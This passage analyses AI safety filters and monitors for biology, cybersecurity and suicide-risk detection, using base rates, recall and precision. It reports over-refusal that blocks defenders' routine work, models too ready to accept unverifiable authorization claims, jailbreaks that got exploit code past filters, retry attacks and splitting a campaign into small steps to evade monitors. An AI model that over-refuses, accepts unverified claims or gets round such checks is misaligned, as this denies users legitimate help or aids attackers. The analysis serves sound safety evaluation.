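On August 7, after a summer suspension of the model under US export controls, Anthropic announced a biology filter that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users can now ask about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and clinicians get more help. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so the company concedes that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It offers some professionals looser safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1 on September 1.

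The update removed the most common false alarms but left the most disruptive ones, which makes sense if homework is far less likely to be dangerous than molecular design. Fallbacks fell by 85%, but the total disruption to users probably fell by less. Precision rose by a factor of about 6.7 (1/0.15) if recall stayed the same, and by less if recall fell.

Whether recall fell is the important unknown. An operator can reduce false alarms in three ways, and they have very different consequences for misses.

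| Change | Effect on false alarms and misses |
|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Fewer false alarms, more misses |
| Improving the ROC curve | Fewer false alarms without more misses |
| Redefining what counts as harmful | Both counts can change because the labels have changed |

Redefinition is the easiest to overlook. If a filter's rules block most of biology, a classifier that blocks the harmless giraffe question has applied them correctly. If the rules are rewritten to allow schoolwork, the same block becomes an error. If the rules stopped covering some kind of dangerous request, misses of that kind would no longer count as errors, even though the requests would be just as dangerous.

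Anthropic's filter has changed in all three ways. When Sharma and colleagues cut the refusal rate from 44% to 1.74% in 2025, they reset the thresholds, but jailbreaks also succeeded less often, so the ROC curve must have improved. The testers had not designed their attacks for the revised system, so the results make it look somewhat better than it is. The refusal rate then fell to 0.38% with a narrower definition that covered only chemical weapons. By contrast, Fable 5 launched with a much wider definition and a large safety margin.

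The August update combined rewritten rules with a retrained classifier, which Anthropic says became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. The company's diagram also shows the boundary moving toward the dangerous side, which looks like a change of threshold. The 85% figure covers all three changes together. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the update.

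The company could separate the three effects by running the old and new classifiers on the same set of requests, which experts had labeled by actual danger, and publishing both ROC curves. Publishing the requests would help attackers, but the error rates would reveal much less. The improvement would be real if the new curve lay above the old one, but if the two coincided, the company would have achieved its 85% by missing more dangerous requests.

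Even this would not settle whether the update was right at a ratio of a million to one. For it to be right, fewer than one in a million of the newly allowed requests could be harmful. By the rule of three, to rule out a higher rate, reviewers would have to read about 3 million of these requests without finding a harmful one. They would also have to recognize a weapons scientist's question when it looked like a student's.

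## Cyberattack requests

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. The testers look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws. A criminal does the same work and may ask an AI model for the same help in the same words. Only the tester has the network owner's permission, but nothing in the request proves it.

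A vaccine researcher's questions can happen to resemble a weapons scientist's, but a penetration tester's requests resemble an attacker's by design. Anthropic points out that penetration testing is risky because its purpose is to imitate an attack. Its legitimacy depends on who does the work and under what authorization.

### What the wording cannot show

Suppose 1,000 users ask for a working exploit for a particular flaw, and 20 of them plan to use it without permission. If attackers and defenders word the request in the same way, the likelihood ratio of the wording is 1 and d′ within this group is zero. A filter that uses only the request text can block all 1,000 users, with a precision of 2%, or allow all 1,000, including the 20 attackers. It could also block some users at random, but more training would not help it identify the attackers. By the rule given earlier, blocking everyone is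 better if a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

A user's claim to have permission helps only while attackers make it less often than defenders. If 80% of the 980 defenders and 20% of the 20 attackers made the claim, only 4 of those 788 users would be attackers, or about 0.5%. Once the attackers learned that the claim worked, all 20 would make it, and their share would rise to 2.5%. Models can also accept such claims too easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

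*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 organizations, and Claude carried out most of the operation by itself. Criminal groups and politically motivated hackers now run similar campaigns.

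### Classifying requests by what they would do

Because a filter cannot check permission, AI companies sort requests by the kind of action involved. Anthropic trained Fable 5's filter to distinguish four classes.

| Class | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block until the company can better limit access to trusted users |
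| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; analyzing logs after an attack | Allow |

The prohibited class covers actions that help attackers far more than defenders. Some of these actions still have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practice evading detection software to test whether their own would detect an attack. Fraud without malware falls outside these classes.

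OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for a programming model released in February 2026, the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. It uses three similar classes. The first, low-risk dual use, covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker. The second, high-risk dual use, includes complex exploitation and large-scale scanning. The third, harmful actions, includes stealing passwords or data from other people's systems. OpenAI warns that even experts who share a set of definitions may disagree about borderline cases.

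These classes change what counts as an error. Fable 5's filter is supposed to block all 1,000 users in the exploit example, because writing exploits is high-risk dual use. Its precision is 100% when judged by class but 2% when judged by what the users intend. A company that counts errors by class can therefore report very few false alarms while turning away nearly every professional penetration tester. Counting by class fairly tests whether the classifier follows its rules, but it doesn't measure how much those rules hinder defenders.

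One of Anthropic's boundaries also moves as other companies' models improve. Fable 5's filter is meant to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models cannot. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would not help an attacker today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

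This definition is a sensible measure of uplift, but it is hard for a filter to apply. When a user asks a model to look for flaws in a program, nobody yet knows whether the program contains an obvious mistake or one that only a leading expert would notice. A filter that checks the model's answer has more information, but it still has to estimate what competing models would have found.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

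GPT-5.3-Codex had a two-stage filter in addition to its trained refusals. A fast classifier checked whether a prompt or answer concerned cybersecurity. If it did, a slower reasoning model assigned it to one of OpenAI's cybersecurity categories. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk requests to weaker models, track risk by account and find conversations to investigate.

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample resembling real traffic. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples. Some were jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and others were borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Security experts labeled each one by hand.

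| Reasoning monitor on hard examples | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The monitor can catch only what the topic classifier passes on. If that classifier recognizes 90% of forbidden content, the two stages together catch about 70% of forbidden prompts and 80% of forbidden answers. These figures would be lower if attackers disguised the subject, and higher if forbidden requests were more obviously about security than the rest. The filter also checks both the prompt and the answer, so it may still stop an answer after missing the prompt.

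The precision figures look poor, but precision on a test set does not carry over to real traffic. The false-positive rate is more informative, and the formula from Axelsson's example gives it if we replace the prevalence with s, the share of forbidden examples in the test:

F = Rs(1 − P) / (P(1 − s))

OpenAI doesn't publish s, so the same results are compatible with very different false-positive rates.

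| Forbidden share of the test set, s | Implied false-positive rate, prompts | Implied false-positive rate, answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 15% | 31% |
| 20% | 33% | 70% |

The precision figures do put an upper limit on s, the share of test answers that were forbidden. A monitor that flagged answers at random would have a precision equal to s, so any monitor that beats guessing has a precision above s. If OpenAI's monitor beats guessing, s is below 24.1%. In that case, the experts considered more than three-quarters of the test answers acceptable, and given how OpenAI built the test, many of these must have been close to the border.

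Forbidden requests are probably rarer in real traffic than in this test, which lowers precision, but hard negatives (borderline harmless exchanges) are probably rarer too, which raises it. Suppose the topic classifier passes 300,000 exchanges to the monitor, 1% of them forbidden. Suppose the monitor catches 88.8% of the forbidden exchanges and wrongly flags 31% of the borderline harmless ones but only 0.5% of the other harmless ones.

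| Borderline share of harmless exchanges | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,400 | 53% |
| 10% | about 10,500 | 20% |
| 30% | about 28,700 | 8.5% |

Precision in use could therefore be about a third of the 24.1% measured in the test, or more than double it. The 31% is the relevant number for a security engineer whose work is all borderline.

OpenAI says it accepted low precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible. It also warns that false alarms add to the volume of automated and human review, which can delay the discovery of real attackers. This weakens the case for a very low threshold. Lowering the threshold always raises the filter's own recall, but beyond some point reviewers may find fewer attackers in time because the queue is longer. The visual search experiments described earlier suggest that reviewers might also miss a larger share of the attackers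 in the cases they review.

### Retries and campaigns

Testers hired to attack the reasoning monitor found many gaps. In 2,151 hours, one group submitted 279 reports of content that the monitor should have blocked, and 132 were confirmed. Another campaign searched for universal jailbreaks for 1,375 hours and found six that worked on all six test requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed its own universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it got forbidden answers to 77.8% of the requests in a test set.

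By the earlier formula for independent retries, each attempt needed only about a 0.75% chance of success to produce that result. A filter that stopped more than 99% of attempts could therefore still fail against most requests from someone willing to try 200 times. But 200 attempts also leave a record, and OpenAI went ahead with the release partly because a user who got past the monitor would still face checks on the whole account. It also planned to fix the jailbreaks that testers had found.

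Checks on the account also help when an attacker, without any jailbreak, splits a campaign into small steps that each look like low-risk work. OpenAI describes this danger as under-studied and concludes that serious cyber risk is best judged by the operation or campaign rather than the single action. Cyberattacks therefore combine features of narrow and diffuse harms. Experts can define ransomware fairly exactly, but one exchange may not show which campaign it belongs to or whether the target's owner agreed.

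### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filter. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and had written code showing how to exploit one. The controls required Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

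The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the added limits as a response to the government's safety and security concerns.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The filter had blocked such work only as part of its safety margin. If Anthropic is right, this miss provided almost no uplift and did almost no harm. Anthropic also says that the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos, but testing other models on the vulnerabilities in the report cannot establish that.

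Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures recall against one known attack, much like signature detection in Axelsson's account, and doesn't cover attacks that nobody has reported. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often, so outsiders cannot tell how many programmers the change interrupted for each attempt it stopped.

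The change probably prevented little direct harm. The system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which according to Anthropic can find the same vulnerabilities, so a persistent user might get them anyway unless that model's own safeguards intervened. The stronger reason for the new classifier was that it helped bring the model back after a miss had led to a 19-day loss of service for all users. A company in that position has reason to block requests even when a miss would barely help attackers, and part of the burden falls on programmers whose harmless work it blocks.

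### Complaints from defenders

Security researchers had complained about the filter even before the change. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organization SANS Institute, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had automatically sent his routine work to Opus 4.8. That work included intrusion response, attack detection and basic forensic analysis. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, reports similar frustration over simple tasks such as analyzing code.

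The blocks Lee complained about were false alarms by Anthropic's own standards, because the company lists incident response and log analysis as benign uses that the filter isn't meant to block. Anthropic replied that it had chosen safety over convenience while it refined the system.

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the filters interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions, but this average is a poor measure of how often they interrupt defenders. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, notes that the figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is an upper limit on total disruption, not a false-positive rate. The figure also covers all users. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the filters interrupted every one of them, those interruptions would add only two percentage points to the average.

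CSO suggests that the filter may have been reacting to the subject of security instead of separating harmless requests from malicious ones. The French article attributes the problem to keyword filters. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Anthropic uses trained classifiers, and in the anonymous test of exam questions described earlier, the filter blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security. A classifier can still rely too heavily on vocabulary, and a forensic report shares more terms with an attack plan than an exam question does. Lee described his first tests and gave no counts, so his experience shows that the problem existed but not how common it was.

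The same launch tests suggest that the filter's recall was high. According to The Hacker News, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defenses. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A very low threshold would likely produce both high recall and frequent false alarms.

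False alarms in this category can contribute to the harm that the filter is meant to prevent. A biologist whose question triggers a filter loses time or a better answer, but if a defender cannot find or fix a flaw, an attacker may use it. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find flaws and disclose them responsibly. A wide safety margin around vulnerability finding could therefore increase the number of successful attacks. Fallback reduces this risk to the extent that the weaker model can do the defender's work.

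### Looser rules for finding flaws

With Fable 5.1, released on September 1, Anthropic began letting all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which people write programs. It still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. A program's owner has the source, but attackers often have only the binary.

Access to source code thus serves as a rough substitute for proof of permission. It works poorly for open-source software, whose code anyone can download, and for defenders who have to examine a supplier's program without its source. Still, it gives the filter some evidence besides the user's word.

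Anthropic's capability tests also support allowing source-code searches while blocking exploits. In a test on open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the 79.4% for the older Opus 5. But it gained full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. In a test on known flaws in Firefox, it wrote working exploits in 98% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. The new model therefore improves on the old one much more at writing exploits than at finding flaws, so this boundary relaxes the filter where a miss gives an attacker the least extra help.

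The new filter has the same two stages as Anthropic's 2026 weapons filter, a probe followed by a classifier. It reached the maximum score on the company's test of harmful examples. It also blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5's filter, though more than Opus 5's. To measure this, Anthropic took real security-related traffic from earlier models and used a language model to identify the purely defensive sessions. Real traffic is better evidence than invented prompts, but the grader has the same limitation as the filter. If an attacker's session looks like maintenance work, the grader will label it defensive, and the filter will be scored as correct for allowing it.

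False alarms fell even though Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, a more skilled model. Part of the drop came from a change in the rules, which no longer block searching source code for difficult flaws. Anthropic also reports fewer blocks on work that already counted as benign under the old rules, such as fixing known flaws and responding to intrusions, so the classifier seems to have improved too.

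Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that cybersecurity blocks were about 60% lower than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, biology blocks about 40% lower, and all blocks about 55% lower. If nearly all blocks belong to these two subjects, we can estimate the share x that concerned cybersecurity under Fable 5.1:

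0.60x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.55

This gives x = 0.75, so security probably accounted for about three-quarters of the interruptions. The estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded.

If recall stayed the same, a 60% fall in blocks means precision rose by a factor of 2.5. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Fable 5.1's maximum score on harmful examples is only weak evidence for this, because a filter can get somewhat worse against new attacks and still score perfectly on an easy test. The filter still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, so the change mostly helped ordinary programmers and defenders doing less sensitive work.

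Anthropic also looks for misuse after the model has answered. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which the model, after each response, receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures cover every kind of misuse, not only hacking. They also measure agreement with a stronger classifier, so they leave out harmful conversations that both the method and the classifier missed.

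If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a 1% false-positive rate would mean that only about 7% of the assessment's flags were correct. That would make it useless for refusing requests, but it can still help decide which conversations to review. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. It runs after the user has the answer, so it can stop a campaign but not the exchange that revealed it.

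### Stricter refusals for suspected users

OpenAI goes further in using evidence about who sends a request. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model the company judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the model with two boundaries for refusing security requests. For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, Astra applies the stricter boundary and refuses most dual-use requests that it would normally allow. The monitoring systems also consider more context for these users.

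The cost rule justifies treating users differently. Let p_u be the probability that a request from user u is harmful before anyone reads it. A filter should refuse when the likelihood ratio of the request exceeds

(1 − p_u) / p_u × C_FP / C_FN

which is the formula for the best slope with the user's own prevalence in place of the overall one. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For a user with p_u of one in 100,000, the filter should refuse only requests that attackers are at least 100 times likelier to send than defenders are. For a user with p_u of one in 1,000, the required ratio is about 1, so the filter should refuse almost anything that attackers send as often as defenders do. The same request can deserve an answer in one account and a refusal in another.

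This approach can distinguish between two people who send identical words, which a filter can't do from a single request alone. It depends on how well the company estimates p_u. If the estimate comes partly from earlier flags, a false alarm can lead to a stricter boundary, which produces more refusals and perhaps more flags. Ten flags with one harmless cause are barely stronger evidence than one. If an attacker is five times as likely as a defender to trigger each flag, treating the ten as independent would multiply the estimated odds that a penetration tester is an attacker by 5^10, or almost 10 million, instead of by little more than five.

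OpenAI says it uses various signals and has people review some cases. It calls enforcement by account a coarse tool and expects its systems to flag some valuable defensive work. In its pre-launch announcement, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company warned users that safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security and some that simply run for a long time.

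Ordinary accounts face strict limits on high-risk work. OpenAI uses a set of tasks to check whether Astra remains useful to defenders. With its standard safeguards, the model completed only 2.4% of the tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, and 7.4% of those that simulated an attack on a network. Defenders who need more access have to apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, much as Anthropic's users can apply to its Cyber Verification Program.

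Astra resists jailbreaks better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, refusing 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial security requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These results are for the model alone, without the separate monitors. Attacking models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the 59% doesn't represent how Sol behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that the performance of the monitor that reads conversations is comparable to that of GPT-5.5.

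A model may refuse more harmful requests because it has better judgment or because it refuses more requests in general. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, refused 87.5% of the adversarial security requests, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. For Astra, OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals across its general safety tests, which suggests a real improvement. But those tests cover many subjects, and a model can become more helpful on most of them while still refusing legitimate requests from penetration testers.

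## Suicidal thoughts and psychological crisis

When a user tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the user is the person most at risk, and a refusal may turn them away when they need help. An operator therefore can't assume that refusing is safe, as they can regard it for weapons and hacking requests, where filters protect other people from the user.

Signs of suicidal thinking are fairly common in chatbot traffic, but deaths by suicide are rare. Some users state a plan in one message, as with narrow harms. Others only hint at their thoughts over weeks of conversation, and they use many of the same words as nurses, novelists and people in mourning.

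### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
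| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows cannot be added together, because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the 0.15% to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users to get 1.35 million people a week. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) still uses the October 2025 estimates, although ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by the time it was published. If the share had stayed the same, that would mean at least 1.5 million people a week.

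To get its estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how much real traffic fitted. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably. We can see why by working backward from the share of users that a detector flags, s, to the true prevalence. Since s = pR + (1 − p)F,

p = (s − F) / (R − F)

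Suppose a detector with 90% recall flags 0.15% of users. The true prevalence is 0.17% if the detector never raises a false alarm, but 0.06% if it wrongly flags one in 1,000 unaffected users. OpenAI does not say whether it corrected its estimates for these errors.

If the true figure is 0.15%, then 15,000 of every 10 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 13,500 of them. It would also flag 99,850 other users, so its precision would be about 12%. Someone who only counted flags would conclude that 1.1% of users were in danger, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI also compares this problem to screening for rare diseases, and accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall.

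False alarms also add up over time, as they do in mammography. If the detector checked every user weekly and its errors were independent, a user who was never in crisis would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag within a year.

### Detecting a statement and predicting an act

The 12% is the share of flagged users who have made a suicidal statement. The share who will go on to attempt suicide is much smaller, and a company can easily confuse the two. If a flag carries no information about the future beyond whether the user made such a statement, then

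Pr(act | flag) = P × Pr(act | statement) + (1 − P) × Pr(act | no statement)

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 500 people who make such a statement attempts suicide in the following month, compared with one in 50,000 other people. About one in 3,900 flagged users would then make an attempt. Even with a detector that identified these statements perfectly, only one in 500 flagged users would make an attempt.

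Psychiatrists have tried for decades to predict suicide, mostly from medical records and questionnaires. A 2019 review by Belsher and colleagues, quoted in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, concluded that the models classify people accurately overall, but that their accuracy in predicting a future suicide "is near zero". *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* reports that models from five countries usually had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, but that most had a precision of at most 1%.

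If one patient in 1,000 will die by suicide, a model with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate is 80% accurate, but its precision is 0.4%, meaning that only about 1 in 250 of the patients it flags will die by suicide.

An older result sets a limit on what such tools can add. A 2016 meta-analysis of exploratory studies and risk scales, which *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* also discusses, found a pooled odds ratio of 4.8. This compares the odds of suicide among people the tool flags with the odds among people it does not flag. In the terms used here,

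odds ratio = (R / F) / ((1 − R) / (1 − F))

For any test better than chance, the second fraction is below 1, so R/F is smaller than the odds ratio. A flag from a test with an odds ratio of 4.8 therefore multiplies the prior odds by less than 4.8. If the prior risk is one in 1,000, the risk after a flag is below 0.5%.

Critics of suicide risk assessment tools conclude that they have little clinical value and may do more harm than good. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object that the critics are preoccupied with precision. They recommend that doctors use the estimated probability itself instead of sorting patients into high and low risk, and choose any threshold to suit the clinical setting. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, note that the number of models has grown substantially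 but their usefulness is still debated.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel are right that a prediction with low precision can still be useful. A precision of 1% could never justify detaining the flagged patients, since 99 of every 100 would not have died, but it could justify an extra appointment. The critics' worry still applies to the patients a model does not flag. With 80% recall, one death in five would occur among them, and a doctor reassured by a low score might ask fewer questions.

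A chatbot has evidence that medical records lack. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided in ChatGPT for months. Their exchanges filled nearly 1,800 pages, while her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how serious her condition was. Recognizing what a user has already written is easier than the prediction Belsher's models were built for, and it can be worth doing even if nobody can predict what that user will do.

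### How the response changes the threshold

The cost rule given earlier assumes that acting on a true case prevents the harm. A crisis message may prevent only part of it. Let D be the damage a crisis would do without any response, and e the share of that damage a response prevents. For a user with probability q of being in crisis, responding prevents expected damage of q × e × D and has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP. It is worthwhile when

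q / (1 − q) > C_FP / (e × D)

The threshold therefore depends on how much harm a needless response does and how well the response works. The figures below are invented, with D set at 100,000 units.

| Response | Cost if needless | Share of damage prevented | Respond when the chance of a crisis exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a helpline and keep talking | 1 | 5% | 0.02% |
| Refuse to talk about it | 20 | 1% | 2% |
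| Alert a parent or friend | 2,000 | 20% | 9% |
| Send the police | 20,000 | 30% | 40% |

On these figures, a user with a 12% chance of being in crisis should see a helpline number, and an alert to a relative would be defensible, but a police visit would not. The same detector can be used for all four responses if each has its own threshold. If a refusal leaves people in crisis worse off, e is negative, and refusing is not justified however likely a crisis is.

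OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct users to people they trust and to helplines, such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. A false alarm does little harm here because the flagged user gets a more careful model, rather than the weaker one used as a fallback in biology.

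A chatbot can refuse to give dangerous information while continuing the conversation, or it can end the conversation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to withhold the information but keep talking, and to offer safer alternatives and local crisis resources. According to NPR, most AI companies have tightened their safeguards in the past year, so that their chatbots no longer encourage suicide or give advice on methods. Withholding that information does little harm to an ordinary user. Ending the conversation does more, because a lonely or grieving person loses someone to talk to, or something that felt like it.

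**Alerting someone.** In September 2025 OpenAI began alerting parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. A small team of trained staff reviews what the automated system flags and contacts the parents if it sees signs of acute distress (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). OpenAI expects some false alarms but considers them better than failing to alert parents. It was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it could not reach a parent.

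OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose someone to receive a similar alert. The feature first warns the user and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. Staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they see a serious concern, the contact learns that self-harm came up but receives no details or transcript. A lower threshold for alerts is reasonable here because a false alarm does less harm when the user has consented in advance and the message reveals little.

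The feature can help only people who have switched it on. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Neither the NPR reporter nor her editor had seen ChatGPT mention it, and the chatbot at first told a colleague that she might be thinking of another app. If 5% of at-risk users had named a contact, even a perfect detector could send alerts for no more than that 5%.

### Whether crisis messages and refusals help

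Nobody has published a good estimate of e for any of these responses. OpenAI's results measure whether ChatGPT replied as intended. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. An automated grader judged 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable on more than 1,000 hard test conversations, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Better replies may well help people, but neither test measured what happened to users afterward.

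Two clinicians judging the same reply agreed on whether it was good 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were good, chance would produce 50% agreement, and the clinicians' figures would correspond to about 0.42 to 0.54 on the chance-corrected scale used in *PreAct-Bench*, whose raters showed similar agreement.

A helpline number is easy to ignore, as Platformer points out, but it seems better than nothing. ChatGPT recommended 988 to Rottenberg, and it is unclear whether she contacted the service. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need someone trained to assess suicide risk who can get them into care. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Platformer that the company was exploring easier ways to reach such experts or an emergency contact.

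The case for alerting a friend rests on research showing that social connection protects against suicide, which is indirect evidence that an automated message would help. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups in which people who had experienced suicidal thoughts said they would like to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, doubts that a chatbot can persuade people who have never told anyone, since many believe they are a burden to others. The feature may therefore work best for people who already have some support.

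### A disputed test of alerts to parents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter settings for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety organization, tested it through its Youth AI Safety Institute, whose funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers received no parent alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. They received alerts only from accounts with weeks of conversation on these subjects. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that they received two alerts in total.

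Recall is better measured by account than by prompt, because several prompts can belong to one crisis, for which one alert is enough. Two alerts in 450 prompts therefore do not mean a recall of 0.4%. If 13 independent accounts each warranted an alert and none produced one, the true recall on such accounts is probably below about 21%.

OpenAI disputes the method. It told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that the testers had not waited the several hours it takes for a link between accounts to become active. Tom Siegel, the institute's director, answered that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. If only five accounts count, the true recall could be as high as 45%, which would still be poor for a safeguard that parents may rely on.

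The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. This would limit false alarms, because a real crisis is more likely after weeks of worrying conversation, but it would also miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis. The result also fits OpenAI's explanation, since accounts with weeks of history had presumably been linked for longer. A third possibility is that the detector flagged the conversation and a reviewer decided against an alert.

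Reviewers are a likely bottleneck. The standfirst of the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. If a company screened a billion weekly users with the detector in the example above, it would have to review 11.3 million people a week. At 200 cases a day, that would take about 11,300 reviewers. Capacity also limits recall. If staff can review K users a week and every alert needs a review, then

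R ≤ K / (pN)

A team of 100 could review 100,000 users a week. Even if every flag were correct, that would cover at most 7% of the 1.5 million users who show signs of suicidal planning. The team would actually have fewer than 1.5 million users to review, because OpenAI can send these alerts only for accounts with a linked parent or trusted contact.

The test also found that, after the launch, ChatGPT itself failed to refer teenagers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should have. Siegel did find its answers in a crisis shorter and better in substance. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior, but test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage settings, even after the testers wrote that they were 13.

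### Misses that build up over a long conversation

A user in crisis who keeps writing gives a filter more chances to notice, but also gives the model more chances to reply badly. If each reply has an independent probability r of being safe, the probability that all k replies are safe is

r^k

If r, the chance of a safe reply in each risky exchange, is 99%, a conversation with 100 such exchanges has a 37% chance of containing no unsafe replies. Raising r to 99.9% raises that chance to 90%. These figures assume that failures are independent, which real failures are not. A model that has once responded as if a false belief were true may be more likely to do so again, because its earlier replies are part of its input.

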